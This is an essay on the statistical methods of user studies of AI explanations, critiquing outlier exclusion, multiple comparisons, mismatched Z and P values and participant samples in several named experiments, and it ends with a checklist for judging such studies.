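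Baer and colleagues paired each ordinary test with a test of whether they could rule out a drop of 10 percentage points. People with the 85% heatmaps were 6.6 points less accurate than people with fully correct ones, with a 95% interval from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The team called this inconclusive. People with the 55% heatmaps were 1.9 points less accurate than people with the 70% heatmaps, and the test ruled out a drop of 10 (P = 0.001). But the 70% group was right only 54.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A drop of 10 points would have put people well below chance, so ruling it out is little evidence about whether the heatmaps' accuracy matters.

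Choosing Δ is the hard part. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, in which patients with back pain say they feel slightly better after a change of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale. A pilot study could measure how far trust ratings have to rise before people accept one more bad route in ten. Lakens suggests that researchers without such a benchmark set Δ to the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This is practical, but it makes what counts as negligible depend on the budget. With 25 people per group, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations would count as negligible.

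### The people missing from the scout results

Yuan and colleagues based their main results on fewer people than had started the game.

| | Proposal only | Brief explanation | Full explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the introduction | 56 | 53 | 58 | 167 |
| Passed the attention checks | 49 | 47 | 52 | 148 |
| Left after removing outliers | 45 | 45 | 45 | 135 |

The attention checks removed between 10% and 13% of each group, so they probably did little to distort the comparison. The outlier exclusions are a greater concern because the team based them on alignment, measured with Kendall's τ, which was also the outcome that the experiment compared. Excluding anyone whose alignment score was unusually high or low at any point in the game removed 4, 2 and 7 people from the three groups.

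A score counted as an outlier if it was more than 1.5 interquartile ranges below the 25th percentile or above the 75th (the interquartile range is the distance between the two). The article does not say whether the team calculated the percentiles for each group separately. If it did, the same score could be an outlier in one group and normal in another. Suppose the middle half of the full-explanation group scored between 0.33 and 0.67. The lower limit would be −0.17, so the rule would exclude a person who scored −0.33. It would exclude no high scores, because the upper limit would be 1.17 and τ cannot exceed 1. If the middle half of the proposal-only group scored between −0.33 and 0.67, the lower limit would be −1.83 and everyone would stay. The rule would then have removed low scores only from the group with explanations.

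Removing outliers within groups also makes people's scores look less varied than they are, so chance differences are more likely to look significant. Karch (2024), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, cites simulations in which this practice raised the false positive rate from the intended 5% to as much as 20%. In *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, André recommends applying one limit to everyone instead. But Karch shows that when the groups really differ, a common limit cuts off the top of the better group and the bottom of the worse one. In one simulation, this shrank the difference by 18%, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 56% of the time. *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, a reply to André, defends exclusion within groups where a common limit would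 make selection bias worse. Karch prefers to keep the outliers and use tests that are less sensitive to them.

The published averages give a rough idea of how much the exclusions could matter. If everyone removed as an outlier had scored −0.33, restoring them would lower the scouts' average scores for learning the mission from 0.2 to 0.16 with bare proposals, from 0.4 to 0.37 with brief explanations, and from 0.5 to 0.39 with full explanations. Explanations would still score higher than bare proposals, but full explanations would hardly differ from brief ones. The finding that participants understood the scouts better with full explanations than with brief ones is most at risk, because restoring a few participants could raise its P values above 0.05.

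Readers could judge this if the article gave the results for all 167 people, as far as their data allow, then for the 148 and the 135. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) do something similar in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*. They had committed in advance to analysing all 128 participants, and they also report the results for the 75 who passed every attention and honesty check. Readers can therefore see that 41% failed at least one check, which an article reporting only the final sample might not have revealed.

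### Counting people and counting judgments

If 25 people each judge eight plans, the experiment has 200 judgments but not 200 independent pieces of evidence, because each person's judgments tend to be alike. With m judgments per person, the number of independent judgments that would be equally informative about a group is roughly

total judgments / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ, between 0 and 1, expresses how much one person's judgments resemble each other. If ρ is 0.2, the 200 judgments are worth about 200 / 2.4 = 83.

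A mixed-effects model deals with this by estimating each person's general tendency along with the effect of the explanation. Truss and colleagues showed people charts that explained an AI's predictions, such as a credit risk, with and without a text by an LLM. They modelled each of the 1,782 pairs of ratings as

rating = baseline + explanation + first or second half + order of conditions + scenario + person + error

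The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26 on five-point scales. The "person" term allows some people to give higher ratings than others, but the model treats the text's effect as the same for everyone, so it overstates the evidence if the text helps some people much more than others. The published figures suggest that this happened. For understanding, the model gives a test statistic of 8.57, but the average change per person divided by its standard deviation was 0.469, which for 128 people implies a statistic of 0.469 × √128 = 5.3. Both statistics are very strong evidence of an effect, but a similar gap could make a doubtful result look significant.

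The analysis needs to account for differences between plans as well as between people. If everyone judges the same four bad plans and one explanation happens to give away the flaw in one of them, the explanations will look better than they would with other plans. A statistical model can include a term for each plan, but only a larger set of plans can show whether the result holds more widely.

### Order effects

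Truss and colleagues showed everyone the same seven charts twice, once with the text and once without, and varied which came first. Even with the order varied, people's memory of the text can hide part of its benefit. Suppose people rate their understanding 3.6 without the text and 4.0 with it, but 3.9 without it if they have already read it. People who start without the text show a benefit of 0.4, people who start with it show 0.1, and the average is 0.25. To check for this, the team repeated the analysis using only the first half of each person's ratings, when nobody had seen the other version. This removes the effect of memory, but it compares different people and so has less statistical power.

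### Many tests

An experiment that runs 20 independent tests on effects that do not exist has a 64% chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level. The scout experiment compared three groups at several points in the game, and Yuan and colleagues mention no correction for multiple comparisons. When they compared understanding between participants given full explanations and those given brief ones, the P values were 0.019, 0.030 and 0.031.

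Whether these results remain significant depends on the correction for multiple tests. The Bonferroni method limits the chance of even one false positive by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests. With three tests the threshold is 0.017, and none of the results passes. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which Truss and colleagues used for their many secondary tests, limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, and all three pass. Because the same people supplied the data at all three points, Bonferroni is probably too strict here, but the three results are also not independent confirmations.

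Baer and colleagues ran five tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, arguing that each answered a separate question. Their argument is easier to accept because they had named the five comparisons before collecting any data. If Yuan and colleagues had named the end of the game as the decisive moment beforehand, a reader could take their P value of 0.031 more or less at face value.

### A Z that does not match its P

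Readers can check some published P values with a calculator, because P can be computed from Z, the distance of a result from "no effect" on the standard bell curve. In their study of plans for a robot with two grippers, Chen and colleagues report that explanations helped people judge an LLM's plans, with Z = −4.59 and P = 0.020. A Z of −4.59 corresponds to a P of about 0.000004, and a P of 0.020 to a Z of about −2.33, so at least one of the reported figures is wrong. Other results in the article have the same fault, including a Z of −5.15 with P = 0.722.

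The likely cause is the way the test treats people whose score did not change. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the changes by size and adds up the ranks of the increases and of the decreases. The smaller sum, W, was 5. People with no change should drop out first. If 29 people are wrongly counted as having changed, W should average 217.5 by chance, with a standard deviation of 46.2, and

Z = (5 − 217.5) / 46.2 = −4.6

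which is the published value. The P value fits a different calculation, in which only nine people changed, eight of them scoring one point higher and one scoring one point lower. That gives W = 5, Z = −2.33 and P = 0.020, and it also reproduces the difference between the published averages of 1.52 and 1.76.

The P value therefore seems to be right, while the Z and the very large effect size of −0.853 that the team calculated from it seem to be wrong. The whole finding comes from only nine people, so an exact calculation is safer than an approximation based on the bell curve, and it gives P = 0.039. The published effect sizes for trust equal Z divided by √60, although the study had 30 participants, so the analysis apparently treated each person's two ratings as if they came from different people.

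Degrees of freedom, the numbers in brackets after t or F, can also show that participants are missing from an analysis. A paired test has one fewer degree of freedom than it has participants. Yuan and colleagues report t(38) for the change in the proposal-only group's understanding, so that test covered 39 of the group's 45 members.

### Deciding on the analysis in advance

In a preregistration, researchers publish a dated record of their hypotheses, number of participants, main outcome, exclusions and tests before they collect data. This makes it harder to try several analyses and report only the one that worked. For the scout experiment, a preregistration could have fixed the rule for outliers, the treatment of tied goals and the decisive point in the game. Researchers can still explore their data afterwards if they label the results as exploratory, as Baer and colleagues did.

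A preregistered study can still use a poor measure. Truss and colleagues preregistered their study, but they measured understanding by agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" and did not test whether participants did. In Baer's exploratory results, people's ratings of an explanation correlated with their accuracy only when the explanation was fully correct. The LLM's texts may also have raised trust by advertising improvements in accuracy, which the prompt told it to include where relevant. The text about faulty circuit boards, for example, told participants that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%.

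### Who takes part, and for how long

The scouts' commanders were students who took part for course credit. Baer's participants were online workers with a university degree, who earned £3 and typically finished in about 12 minutes. Neither group resembles trained operators, who know the consequences of a wrong decision and often know facts that are not on the screen. An experienced rescuer might reject the flooded corridor without needing an explanation, so explanations would add less. But the same rescuer might also make better use of a remark about an old water reading than a student could.

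*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that most studies recruit non-experts. It recommends repeating experiments with other groups and testing participants' knowledge instead of asking them to rate it. Of the 121 studies in the review of human-centred explainability, only 34 reported what participants knew about AI.

Most sessions last less than an hour, but people may work with an agent for years. *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* (Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues) cites a review which found that trust in robots tends to start low and rise with experience, while trust in AI without a body often starts high and falls. A short session shows only the start of either trend. An explanation that reassures newcomers to a robot might make no difference a month later, and one that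 lowers users' initial trust in an LLM agent might only teach them sooner what they would have learned from its mistakes. To find out, an experimenter would have to bring the same people back over several weeks and record whether they still read the explanations.

### A checklist for judging a study

- Did one group see the plans without reasons, and did all groups judge the same plans at the same moment?
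- Did some of the plans fail, and does the study report how many good and bad ones people accepted?
- Could people have copied their answers about the system's goals from the screen?
- How small a difference could groups of this size detect?
- If the study reports no effect, does its confidence interval exclude differences that would matter?
- How many people did the researchers remove from each group, and does the result hold with them included?
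- Does the analysis allow for several judgments by the same person and for the number of tests?
- Did the researchers choose the main outcome and the exclusions before they saw the data?
- Do the published averages, test statistics and P values agree with one another?
- Do the participants resemble the people who will use the system, and did they use it for long enough?
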